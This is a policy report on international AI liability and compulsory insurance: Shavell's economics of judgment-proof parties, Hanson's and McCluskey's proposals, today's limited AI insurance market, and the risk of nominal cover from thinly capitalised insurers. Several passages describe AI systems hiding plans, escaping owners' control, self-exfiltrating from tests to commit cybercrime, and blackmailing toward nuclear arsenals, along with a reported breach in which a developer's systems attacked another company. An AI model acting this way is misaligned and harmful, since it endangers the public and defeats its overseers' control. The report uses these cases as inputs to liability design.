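# International agreements on AI liability and insurance: enforcement and the risk of insurers that cannot pay

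## What is the proposal, and why would it have to be international?

AI liability insurance pays out when an AI system injures people, damages property or causes other losses for which the insured company is legally liable. A few economists and lawyers want governments to require frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to carry it. Most of them would combine this requirement with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its systems cause whether or not it was careless. Car drivers and nuclear operators already have to carry some form of insurance.

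AI development is easier to move abroad than a power station, and it can cause harm in any country. If only one country requires developers to carry insurance, the requirement will have gaps, and closing them takes an international agreement. Under such an agreement, however, a developer could meet the requirement with a policy from an insurer that is licensed in a lenient country and has too little money to pay claims.

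### Why the law makes drivers insure

Under the negligence rule, a person who causes an accident pays only if they took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability they pay regardless. Either rule influences people only to the extent that they have assets to lose. The standard treatment of this problem is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Someone with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 judgment will behave as though the judgment were for $30,000.

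In Shavell's notation, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and ℓ is the loss if an accident happens. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ. Under strict liability, an injurer who is indifferent to risk and whose assets y are smaller than ℓ minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care. Limited assets also distort the injurer's earlier choice of whether to take up the activity at all, because part of its expected cost falls on other people.

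Figures from a later article, Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), illustrate this if applied to a driver. Suppose she has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $1,000 safety device would cut the chance to 7%. The device would reduce expected harm by $3,000. But she owns only $20,000, so it would reduce her own expected loss by just $600 (3% of $20,000), and she doesn't buy it. She won't buy insurance voluntarily either, because full cover costs $10,000 at a fair price, and $8,000 of that would pay for losses she could never have paid herself.

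Compulsory insurance, a legal duty to hold a stated amount of cover before carrying on an activity, changes her calculation. If the insurer can tell whether she has fitted the device, it will charge her $7,000 with it instead of $10,000, so she fits it. If it can't tell, it charges the same either way, and the fully insured driver has less reason to be careful than she had with her own $20,000 at stake. A duty to insure can therefore make behaviour worse. It may also keep parties with few assets from activities they ought to be free to take up, as Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

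Shavell showed in 1986 that judgment-proofness does more damage under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose that due care means fitting the $1,000 device. Under negligence, the driver who fits it escapes liability altogether. This saves her an expected $2,000 (10% of her $20,000), so she fits it even though she is poor. Under strict liability, the same device saves her only the $600. A legislature that moves AI developers from negligence to strict liability therefore makes their ability to pay more important.

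### Hanson's "Foom Liability"

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system set to improve itself finds an enormous improvement, rapidly becomes far more capable, ends up with values that its owners neither chose nor noticed in time, and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people in the debate. He wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the danger is large and little harm if it is small.

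Many things have to go wrong at once in that scenario, so Hanson expects many near misses for every full catastrophe. In a near miss, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, or break free of its owners but lack the abilities to do existential damage. Nobody can sue after extinction, but people hurt by a near miss can, and a developer working to avoid near misses is also working to avoid the catastrophe. The proposal depends on this link. Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, relies on a similar one in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), with the explicit condition that lesser disasters are correlated with the worst ones. If the most dangerous systems cause no near misses before a catastrophe, liability for near misses does little to prevent it.

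Hanson argues that strict liability should apply to foom because the proper level of care against it is hard to judge. The law already applies strict liability to dynamite and pet tigers for this reason. Courts judge drivers by negligence because everyone has a fair idea of what careful driving looks like.

Some harms will also never lead to a penalty. If a developer pays for only one harm in four, and pays exactly the victim's loss each time, it faces a quarter of the deterrent it should. Punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, make up the difference.

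Finally, whoever causes the harm may not have enough money to compensate for it. Anyone at substantial risk of liability should therefore have to carry insurance to prove that they could pay.

Hanson's formula for the damages is

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero and F a multiplier above one. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: self-improvement, agency, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, greatly changed values, a fight with the owner for control, and theft of other people's property. Hanson left M and F open, as the things to argue about. Suppose, for illustration, that M is $1 million and F is 2. A $10 million harm with three of the conditions present costs the developer $88 million, and with all eight it costs about $2.8 billion. In 2024 Hanson added that most of the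 surplus should go to some much more diffuse recipient than the victims.

The punitive step and the insurance step conflict. Shavell points out that raising damages to make up for harms that escape liability works only if the injurer can pay the higher sum. A steep multiplier therefore makes more developers judgment-proof and leaves their insurers to cover more. Yet American law may not allow insurance against punitive damages. A statute could lift that bar for AI, but Hanson's post does not discuss this. The law professor Gabriel Weil has also proposed punitive damages, as a way to charge developers for risks too large to insure. Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), objects that this might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution and that such an indirect signal may not make anyone more careful.

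### McCluskey's reply

Hanson updated the post with a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known believer in the foom scenario: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, took up the worldwide version in 2023. He wanted the most ambitious AI laboratories everywhere to carry insurance against something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. He did not pretend that the figure was precise. One case he imagined was an AI system that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals and is then shut down without clear harm to any innocent person. He guessed at a penalty of $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. (Ordinary liability law would struggle even to open that case, since it compensates harm and here there is hardly any.)

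McCluskey also guessed that liability would supply about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because the worst accidents would cost more than any company could pay, but he thought that was still worth having. He worried about an overconfident laboratory training a system that its insurer gives a 5% chance of starting a minor war and that he gives a 5% chance of killing everybody. The insurer could charge a high premium for the risk of war without believing that the system might kill everybody.

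McCluskey thought an international agreement was necessary for the risks that worried him most, and he expected it to run into difficulties that an outright ban would not. Some countries, he wrote, would let fly-by-night insurers, which lack the capital or the intention to pay, sell policies that would cover little of the liability in practice. This warning does not depend on his numbers, which are all guesses, including the 5% chance he gave such a scheme of producing an important safety benefit.

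To assess whether the big developers are judgment-proof, Trout compared a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover, with their finances in mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could plainly pay. Many of the start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI might have raised the money or gone bankrupt, depending on how its investors reacted. Investors had valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but it did not hold that amount in cash, and a disaster big enough to produce such a judgment would probably lower the valuation. Trout called the start-ups' prospects volatile and expected them to end up either very judgment-proof or not at all.

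Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness, or being unable to pay the damages one owes, is not the industry's main distortion. He thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more. So for a rich company facing a $20 billion accident, the main use of compulsory insurance is to bring in an outsider who has money at stake and doesn't share the founders' optimism. The original argument, that developers couldn't pay for the harm they cause, still holds for smaller developers and for harms far above $20 billion.

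### Why one country cannot do it alone

If a single country adopted the whole package and applied it to anyone who trains a frontier model on its soil, the simplest response would be to train elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists regulatory arbitrage, where firms relocate to avoid stricter rules, among the problems that countries struggle to handle without strong coordination.

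The country could instead require insurance for any AI service sold to its residents. That rule is much harder to avoid and may be enough for ordinary commercial products, but it does not apply to accidents unrelated to a sale. In one of Trout's examples, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims may live in a country where the developer has no customers, no office and no assets for a court to seize.

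A government that required insurance on its own would also put its developers at a financial disadvantage. In the scenarios that McCluskey sketched, a policy for a leading laboratory costs between $3 billion and $10 billion. A rival in a country without the requirement could spend that money on computing power instead. Developers would probably object to bearing this cost in the middle of a race. Some might leave, and those that stay and pay may well be the more careful ones, so the requirement could miss the careless laboratories.

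*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), by Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics, is the fullest account of how harm from AI crosses borders. It begins with an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, an American company, after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Even with one victim and one false statement, it was unclear which country's courts should hear the claim and which country's law should apply. The mayor's claim did not go ahead, so the questions stayed open.

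In Tran's next example, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and the chatbot gives patients wrong information. Local courts can reach the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. Errors in a base model spread to the products other companies build on it, so a single fault can appear in many countries at once. The most extreme cases are catastrophes that no single state could regulate or compensate for. Tran expects cross-border harm to become more frequent and more severe. The paper is openly conceptual, and it bases this forecast on reasoning about the industry's structure rather than on a count of incidents. The argument here depends only on the weaker claim that when harm does cross a border, a purely national rule often leaves the victim with nobody to collect from.

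Coordination also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and can involve long negotiations. Long negotiations are poorly suited to a technology that changes from month to month.

### What countries would be agreeing to

An international agreement on AI liability and insurance could set a common liability rule, create a common duty to insure, or commit each country to accepting the others' insurers. Countries could agree on one of these without agreeing on the others.

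A common liability rule would settle who pays for what, though its supporters disagree on the terms. Hanson wants damages that can be many times the harm. Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), follows nuclear law and would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, place that liability on them alone (known as channelling) and cap it, partly so that insurers will be willing to cover the risk. But with only a liability rule, a victim could win a judgment against a company that has no money to pay it.

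A common duty to insure sets who must hold cover and how much. Tran finds two ways of setting the amount in the nuclear treaties. The Paris Convention requires at least €700 million of private cover, with state money above it, while the Vienna Convention lets members set their own limits. A uniform minimum of that size could exclude countries with little capital or weak insurance markets. Letting each government set the amount allows those countries to join, but gives developers a reason to seek out the country with the lowest requirement.

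The fly-by-night problem arises when countries accept each other's insurers. Suppose a developer in one country buys its policy from an insurer licensed in a second, and its system does damage in a third. There is a strong practical case for accepting foreign policies, because if every country insisted on insurers it had licensed itself, the developer would need separate cover in each, and many national markets could not supply it. But the country where the damage occurs then relies on the licensing country to make sure the insurer can pay (home-state supervision). The licensing country gets the business and may suffer none of the damage. By Shavell's logic, a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe itself gains nothing from insuring losses beyond its own assets, so it will buy the cheapest policy that satisfies the law without being choosy about the insurer.

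## How much AI liability cover can be bought today?

At the end of 2026, insurers advertise policy limits of up to about $50 million for specialised AI cover. OpenAI has reportedly arranged $300 million of cover through a broker. Peter McCluskey's proposal would require at least $10 billion.

### What insurers sell

Most of these figures come from two sources. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) is a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It recommends a scheme for verifying AI systems that its sponsor, Fathom, promotes. *AI runs into its next big obstacle* is an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times.

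| Policy | What it covers | Largest limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulation | $25 million | CSIS |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents certified against AIUC's own standard | $50 million | CSIS |
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | $50 million | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI's own cover, through the broker Aon | Emerging AI risks | $300 million (reported in 2025) | CSIS |

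Insurers designed most specialised AI cover for companies that use AI rather than for those that train frontier models. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays out when a system's accuracy falls below a level that insurer and customer agreed in advance. That suits a lender that uses AI to screen mortgages, but it is a poor fit for a developer whose model escapes from a test and breaks into other people's computers.

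Policy wording can narrow cover further. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, some AI policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. No frontier developer can fully explain its models, so that exclusion could leave frontier developers with very little cover.

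George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in advertising a shortage, but the large brokers agree with him. Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage arm of Marsh, thinks there is too little capacity for every kind of risk the AI boom creates, though he thinks this is changing. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by a coalition that includes AIUC and Aon, forecasts that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the whole industry coordinates.

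China is using government policy to expand the supply of cover. In March 2026 four state bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, naming AI as a priority and calling for a national system of risk reserves. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for generative AI, but only against claims over intellectual property, likeness and reputation. CSIS gives no policy limit for it. Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, but that figure is for a broad category and doesn't show how much cover one AI developer could buy.

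European products are similarly narrow, and those from AXA XL and QBE are not aimed at catastrophes that injure strangers. AXA XL covers data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. *The coverage gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, reports that QBE covers fines under the same Act if the customer can show it followed the Act's governance rules.

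Businesses want insurance against AI risks, so a lack of demand isn't what limits the market. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, surveyed 600 corporate buyers in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% wanted cover designed for AI threats, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

### What ordinary policies cover and exclude

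Companies also carry older general policies written without generative AI in mind. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 classes of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusion regimes. They found that insurers explicitly cover some AI losses and explicitly exclude others, while older policies don't mention a third group. Insurers call this third group "silent" cover.

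Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers is silent, meaning that the contracts don't mention it. The July coalition report gives the same figure for insurers' exposure to AI agents, but Aon contributed to that report, so the two figures may have the same source. Nobody can measure silent risk precisely, but if the estimate is even roughly right, insurers have never charged for most of the AI risk they carry.

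Courts often decide whether silent cover pays. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. RAND, another American think tank, warned in a 2026 report that AI losses don't fit neatly into existing insurance categories, which could lead to disputes.

Insurers have begun to replace silence with exclusions. Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms that most commercial insurers in the United States use, and in January 2026 it released optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies, the basic cover that businesses buy against injuring other people or damaging their property. The two main forms differ in scope:

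- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The last category includes defamation and copyright infringement in advertisements.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury cover and leaves the cover for physical harm in place.

If a shop's chatbot gives faulty instructions for installing a dishwasher and a customer's kitchen floods, only CG 40 47, not CG 40 48, would remove the shop's cover for the damage. Either form would remove cover if the chatbot made up a fraud case against a rival business. Such claims can be large. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because Google's AI search summaries included a made-up lawsuit against it.

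Some insurers want broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the defendant could lose its cover because of a plaintiff's allegation alone. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law, and state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Cover has shrunk less than these filings allow, because filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG, for example, adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically and told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use the exclusions.

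In October 2026 Studer wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. He warned that Marsh would advise clients to use other insurers if theirs imposed such exclusions. Marsh is the world's largest insurance broker and can move a lot of business between insurers, so its pressure may preserve silent cover for ordinary companies. But that pressure doesn't create the capital needed to insure a frontier developer for billions.

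### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, is the clearest statement by a developer about its own position. As quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". National Law Review reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that its existing insurance may not cover all its potential liability for misuse of its models or for the models' own behaviour. It called the market for AI insurance "nascent" and said that it might be unable to buy some kinds of cover.

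Lawyers write these passages to protect a company from investors who might later complain that nobody warned them, so they list nearly everything that could go wrong. Anthropic's warning is therefore not an estimate of the insurance industry's capacity, but it fits the company's own experience. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance didn't fully pay for this, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The dispute was over books and nobody was hurt, yet the settlement is 30 times Munich Re's limit and five times OpenAI's reported cover.

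Anthropic could afford it, since the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's funds at $131 billion, more than the top of McCluskey's range. Cristian Trout's mid-2025 doubts about whether the start-ups could pay a $20 billion judgment therefore look out of date for Anthropic. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a disaster destroyed its revenue, victims might have to compete with suppliers for its remaining money.

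Developers have looked for substitutes for insurance. CSIS, citing 2025 press reports, says OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored setting up a captive insurer, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, and that Anthropic was considering using investors' money for future settlements. Google, Meta and Microsoft have used captives for some of their risks since the 2010s. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, expects the major AI companies to insure themselves through captives if insurers exclude catastrophes. A captive mostly holds its owner's money, so unless it buys reinsurance, it adds little to what victims could collect.

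### Why the limits are so low

In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in 2025 and found that it failed three. Two of these were the size of the maximum possible loss and whether the insurer can see what its customer is doing. CSIS gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

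Insurers have little loss history to work from, and past losses vary too widely to give a useful average. CSIS lists losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot gave a passenger false information to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Trout thinks people exaggerate the problem of missing loss data. He argues that every new risk starts without a loss history, and that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Nuclear insurers still estimated their risk reasonably well. By the 1970s they expected one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which was the right order of magnitude, while a US government report estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout's employer sells AI cover, but the nuclear example is a good reply to the claim that insurers can't price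 a risk without decades of data.

He is more worried about the speed of change, since insurers may learn little about next year's models from last year's losses. Frontier developers also restrict access to their most capable systems, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this leaves insurers unable to evaluate those systems.

A larger obstacle is that one faulty model can produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies with a limit of $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, $150 million will almost always be enough to pay them. But suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer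 pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Insuring the developers directly doesn't remove the problem, because there are only a handful of them, too few for losses to average out. An insurer that covers a developer may also cover many of the businesses that use the developer's model.

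The sums could also exceed what insurers can pay. The July coalition report estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. That is five times the $20 billion that Trout earlier took as the rough limit of what commercial insurers could cover. PYMNTS notes that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also expect worries about insurability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and they expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyber risk. They may be right about chatbots and hiring tools, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

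### What a duty to buy $10 billion would do

Munich Re's $50 million is 0.5% of McCluskey's $10 billion minimum and 0.05% of his $100 billion maximum. A developer could combine policies from several insurers, but reaching $10 billion would take 200 policies of $50 million, all exposed to the same accident. The top of Kalinich's estimate for a loss at one company, $500 million, is 5% of McCluskey's minimum. McCluskey based his figures on the harm he feared rather than on what insurers could supply.

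If governments strictly enforced a $10 billion insurance duty and accepted only independent insurers, careful and careless developers alike would have to stop frontier development until the insurance existed. This effective ban would not meet Robin Hanson's aim of a policy that does little harm if the danger turns out to be small.

Governments might not let the halt last. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, insurers restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. According to Trout, major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped because bank loans often require such cover, and the US government stepped in with subsidised insurance and reinsurance. If AI developers were required to buy far more cover than insurers could supply, governments would face the same pressure to back it. A rich country could provide that backing for its own developers, but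 a poorer one might not be able to.

A law could instead accept a developer's own assets as financial security. Anthropic could then meet a $10 billion requirement without insurance, but its models would not get an insurer's outside check. Smaller developers would still need a policy.

Nominal cover, which satisfies the law on paper but would pay little of a large loss, is the easiest way to comply. It needs no new capital or public money, and it lets training continue. A government that wants neither to stop its developers nor to guarantee their debts has a reason to accept such policies, and an insurer with $50 million can easily issue a certificate for $10 billion that it could not pay. The temptation grows as a treaty sets the required cover further above what sound insurers can sell. A requirement that began near $500 million and rose with the market would be easier to meet with real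 cover, but for years it would leave most of a catastrophe uninsured.

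## Why would a developer buy cover that pays little, and what forms does it take?

People who insure a house against fire want an insurer that can pay, because they lose the money if it can't, but they can't easily tell whether it can. Dai and Watt (2023), in *Adverse Selection with the Boot on the Other Foot*, point out that an insurer knows its own chance of defaulting better than its customers do, and that this chance affects what a policy is worth to them.

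If a developer buys liability cover far above its own assets and its insurer fails after a catastrophe, the developer goes bankrupt, as it would have with no insurance, and the victims bear the shortfall. The developer may therefore knowingly choose a weak insurer because its cover is cheap.

### What Shavell's models predict

Shavell's 1986 article explains why such a developer would rather not insure at all. Like the driver with $20,000, it would be paying mostly for losses it could never have covered itself. An injurer who is indifferent to risk therefore buys no cover, while one who dislikes risk buys full cover if his assets are above a certain level and none if they are below it. Suppose a person faces a 10% chance of owing $100,000, and her satisfaction rises with the square root of her wealth. By Shavell's formula, she buys no cover if she owns less than about $52,600. Companies are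 typically indifferent to risk, as Trout notes, so a developer that can't pay for a catastrophe can be expected to insure against it only if the law requires it.

In 2005 Shavell analysed the usual legal rule, which requires a party's insurance and assets together to reach a set sum, z. A party whose assets fall short of z buys only enough cover to make up the difference, because any more would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else.

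A duty to insure makes parties bear more of the risk they create. Someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm faces an expected cost of only $1,000, because he can lose no more than he has. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000.

It also gives him more reason to be careful, as it did the driver, if the insurer can observe his precautions. He then behaves as though he owned the required sum, z. In Shavell's notation, he minimises x + p(x)z instead of x + p(x)y, where x is the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident and y his own assets. This result assumes that insurers always pay what they promise, and Shavell doesn't relax that assumption.

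### When the insurer is judgment-proof too

Suppose instead that the insurer has capital of only k, much less than it has promised, and nobody checks. After a catastrophe it pays k and collapses. Its expected cost is therefore p(x)k, and it can break even by charging that. The developer loses its own assets, y, as before. As long as y and k together are less than the harm, the developer minimises

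x + p(x)(y + k)

A legislature could multiply the required sum z by ten without changing what the developer pays or how careful the developer is.

A developer might have a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. The law requires $50 billion of cover, and claimants could reach $10 billion of the developer's own assets. A sound insurer's fair premium is $500 million a year, which is 1% of $50 billion. An insurer with $0.5 billion of capital can lose no more than that, so it can break even on a premium of $5 million. A safety measure that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $250 million a year, so the developer ought to adopt it.

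| | No insurance | Weak insurer | Sound insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium | none | $5 million | $500 million |
| Developer's own expected loss | $100 million | $100 million | none |
| Developer's total expected cost without the safety measure | $100 million | $105 million | $500 million |
| What halving the risk saves the developer | $50 million | $52.5 million | $250 million |
| Does it spend $100 million on safety? | No | No | Yes |
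| Most that victims can collect | $10 billion | $10.5 billion | $50 billion |

The weak policy changes almost nothing. It costs the developer $5 million more than having no insurance, in effect a fee for a licence to operate, and adds $0.5 billion to what victims could collect after a $50 billion loss. For the developer to adopt the safety measure, its insurer would need at least $10 billion of capital, a fifth of the cover stated on the certificate.

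Weak cover also lets projects go ahead that shouldn't. Even with the safety measure, the developer's project costs $100 million a year in precautions and $250 million in expected harm. If it earns $300 million a year before these costs, it isn't worth its risk to society. A developer with a sound insurer would have to pay the full $350 million and would give the project up. With the weak insurer, the developer pays $105 million, skips the safety measure and makes a profit.

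Selling such policies is attractive too. A sound policy and the safety measure together cost the developer $350 million a year. With a weak policy, the developer bears an expected loss of $100 million itself, so it saves money if the premium is below $250 million. An insurer charging $50 million would have an expected profit of $45 million a year on capital of $500 million. It would also have about a 90% chance of going its first ten years without a claim, and its accounts would look excellent during that time.

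The example leaves out overheads, profit in the fair premium and any deductible (the part of a loss that the insured pays itself), and it assumes only one possible size of accident. Adding overheads would probably widen the gap between the two premiums, because investors want a return for keeping $50 billion available. Even 2% a year would add $1 billion to the sound insurer's price, compared with $10 million for the weak one.

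It matters more that the sound insurer in the example can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is $500 million either way, and the fully insured developer has no financial reason to spend on safety. The developer with the weak policy could still lose $10 billion of its own, so it would pay up to $50 million a year to halve the risk. A sound insurer that knows nothing about AI could therefore leave a developer less careful than a nearly worthless policy would, although the victims would at least be paid. A large deductible would restore some of the developer's caution.

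Demand for weak cover also exists outside AI. Harrington, in *Public Policy and Property-Liability Insurance*, a paper on the regulation of American insurers, expects people with few assets to want "low-premium, low-quality compulsory liability coverage" and the market to supply it. He gives this as a reason for governments to supervise insurers' finances wherever they make insurance compulsory. He also considers making customers bear part of the loss when their insurer fails, so that they choose insurers more carefully. That may work for a business insuring its own warehouse, but not when a judgment-proof party's liability insurer fails, because the loss then falls on the victim.

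### Losses that no insurer could pay

Any insurer is judgment-proof against a large enough loss, as one with $0.5 billion would be against a loss of $50 billion. Weil (2026) concedes this in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, even though he argues for compulsory insurance. He argues that an insurer is a better judge of safety than an auditor whom the developer picks and pays, because an insurer that misjudges the risk has to pay claims. He accepts that this advantage disappears for extreme and very unlikely catastrophes. Losses would far exceed what the insurer could pay, so the risk is unlikely to affect the premium, and the insurer has no more at stake than the auditor.

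In the example above, the weak insurer would charge the same $5 million whether the possible loss was $50 billion or $16 trillion, which is an estimate Weil cites for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, thought that even damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, for instance after the failure of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, might test the limits of what anyone can insure.

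Weil would require cover only for harms that private capital can pay for. He would deal with the rest by other means, including public oversight and a duty on insurers to disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones. He also argues that better security against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents should make both small accidents and catastrophes less likely. He points to the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach exposed weakened safeguards and broken containment, failures that he expects a catastrophe to involve too.

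With this argument, the developer in the example could have reason to adopt the safety measure. Suppose the developer also has a 30% chance each year of a $400 million accident, which even the weak insurer could pay for, and the measure halves that risk too. The measure now saves another $60 million a year, or $112.5 million in all, so the developer adopts it. But most of this effect comes from liability. Without insurance, a developer with $10 billion would have to pay for a $400 million accident itself, so the measure would save it the same $60 million.

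The insurer adds the outside opinion that Trout values. A developer that overestimates its own safety might put the chance of the smaller accident at 5%, but an insurer that expects 30% will set the premium for 30%. Even a thinly capitalised insurer has a reason to estimate this chance accurately, as long as the claims are small enough for it to pay. Weil's argument, like Hanson's, extends to the catastrophe itself only if there is a real link between small accidents and large ones.

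Weil thinks the government's remaining work would be fairly simple, since it would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers follow standard solvency rules. That is plausible for insurers the government licenses itself, but supervision differs between countries, and a developer can buy cover abroad.

### Insurers with little money behind them

The weak insurer in the example has thin capital, which is the simplest form of nominal cover. Insurers can end up with too little capital without intending to cheat anyone, partly because they collect premiums long before they pay claims. Bohn and Hall, in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, describe selling policies as a way for an insurer to borrow from its customers. Where a guarantee fund protects those customers, even a very risky insurer can borrow this way at a rate that doesn't reflect its chance of default. Bohn and Hall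 found that American property and casualty insurers that failed had tended to increase their premium income excessively in the years before.

Auditors and rating agencies can miss the signs that an insurer may be unable to pay. Harrington describes Mission, Integrity and Transit Casualty, three large American insurers that failed in the 1980s. They had been in business for many years, leading accountancy firms audited them, and the main rating agency, A.M. Best, gave them its highest rating almost until regulators stepped in. They had expanded quickly into risky liability cover, such as for toxic waste and drug manufacturers. The officials who wound them up estimated a combined shortfall of $5 billion, though the figure for Transit Casualty, more than half of the total, was very uncertain.

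A congressional inquiry blamed fraud, mismanagement and poor regulation. Harrington thinks this is exaggerated, because the number and size of claims had risen in ways that were hard to predict. Some insurers may still have gambled once they were in trouble. For AI, the difficulty of predicting claims is the more worrying explanation. If experienced insurers could badly underestimate claims against drug companies, an honest AI insurer could make the same mistake about a new technology and discover only when the claims arrived that it had too little capital.

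A captive insurer, which the developer itself owns, can provide even less. Suppose the developer in the example moves $0.5 billion of its $10 billion into a captive, which issues the $50 billion policy. Victims could still collect only $10 billion in total, $0.5 billion less than with the weak outside insurer. Nobody from outside would have examined the developer's safety either.

The captive might at least protect its $0.5 billion from the developer's other creditors, unless it has lent the money back to its owner. Trout would not let developers meet an AI insurance mandate with pure captives, which insure only their owners. He prefers a specialised insurer or a mutual, which its customers own jointly. If several developers owned a mutual, each would stand to lose money from the others' accidents and so would have a reason to watch the others.

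Fronting is harder to spot. A locally licensed insurer issues the policy and passes nearly all the risk to a reinsurer, often in another country. This can be sensible when the local insurer is small and the reinsurer is strong. But the local insurer still owes the whole sum if the reinsurer fails or refuses to pay. If an insurer with $0.5 billion of capital issues a $50 billion policy and reinsures 99% of it, the insurer looks safe only because it counts the reinsurer's promise as an asset.

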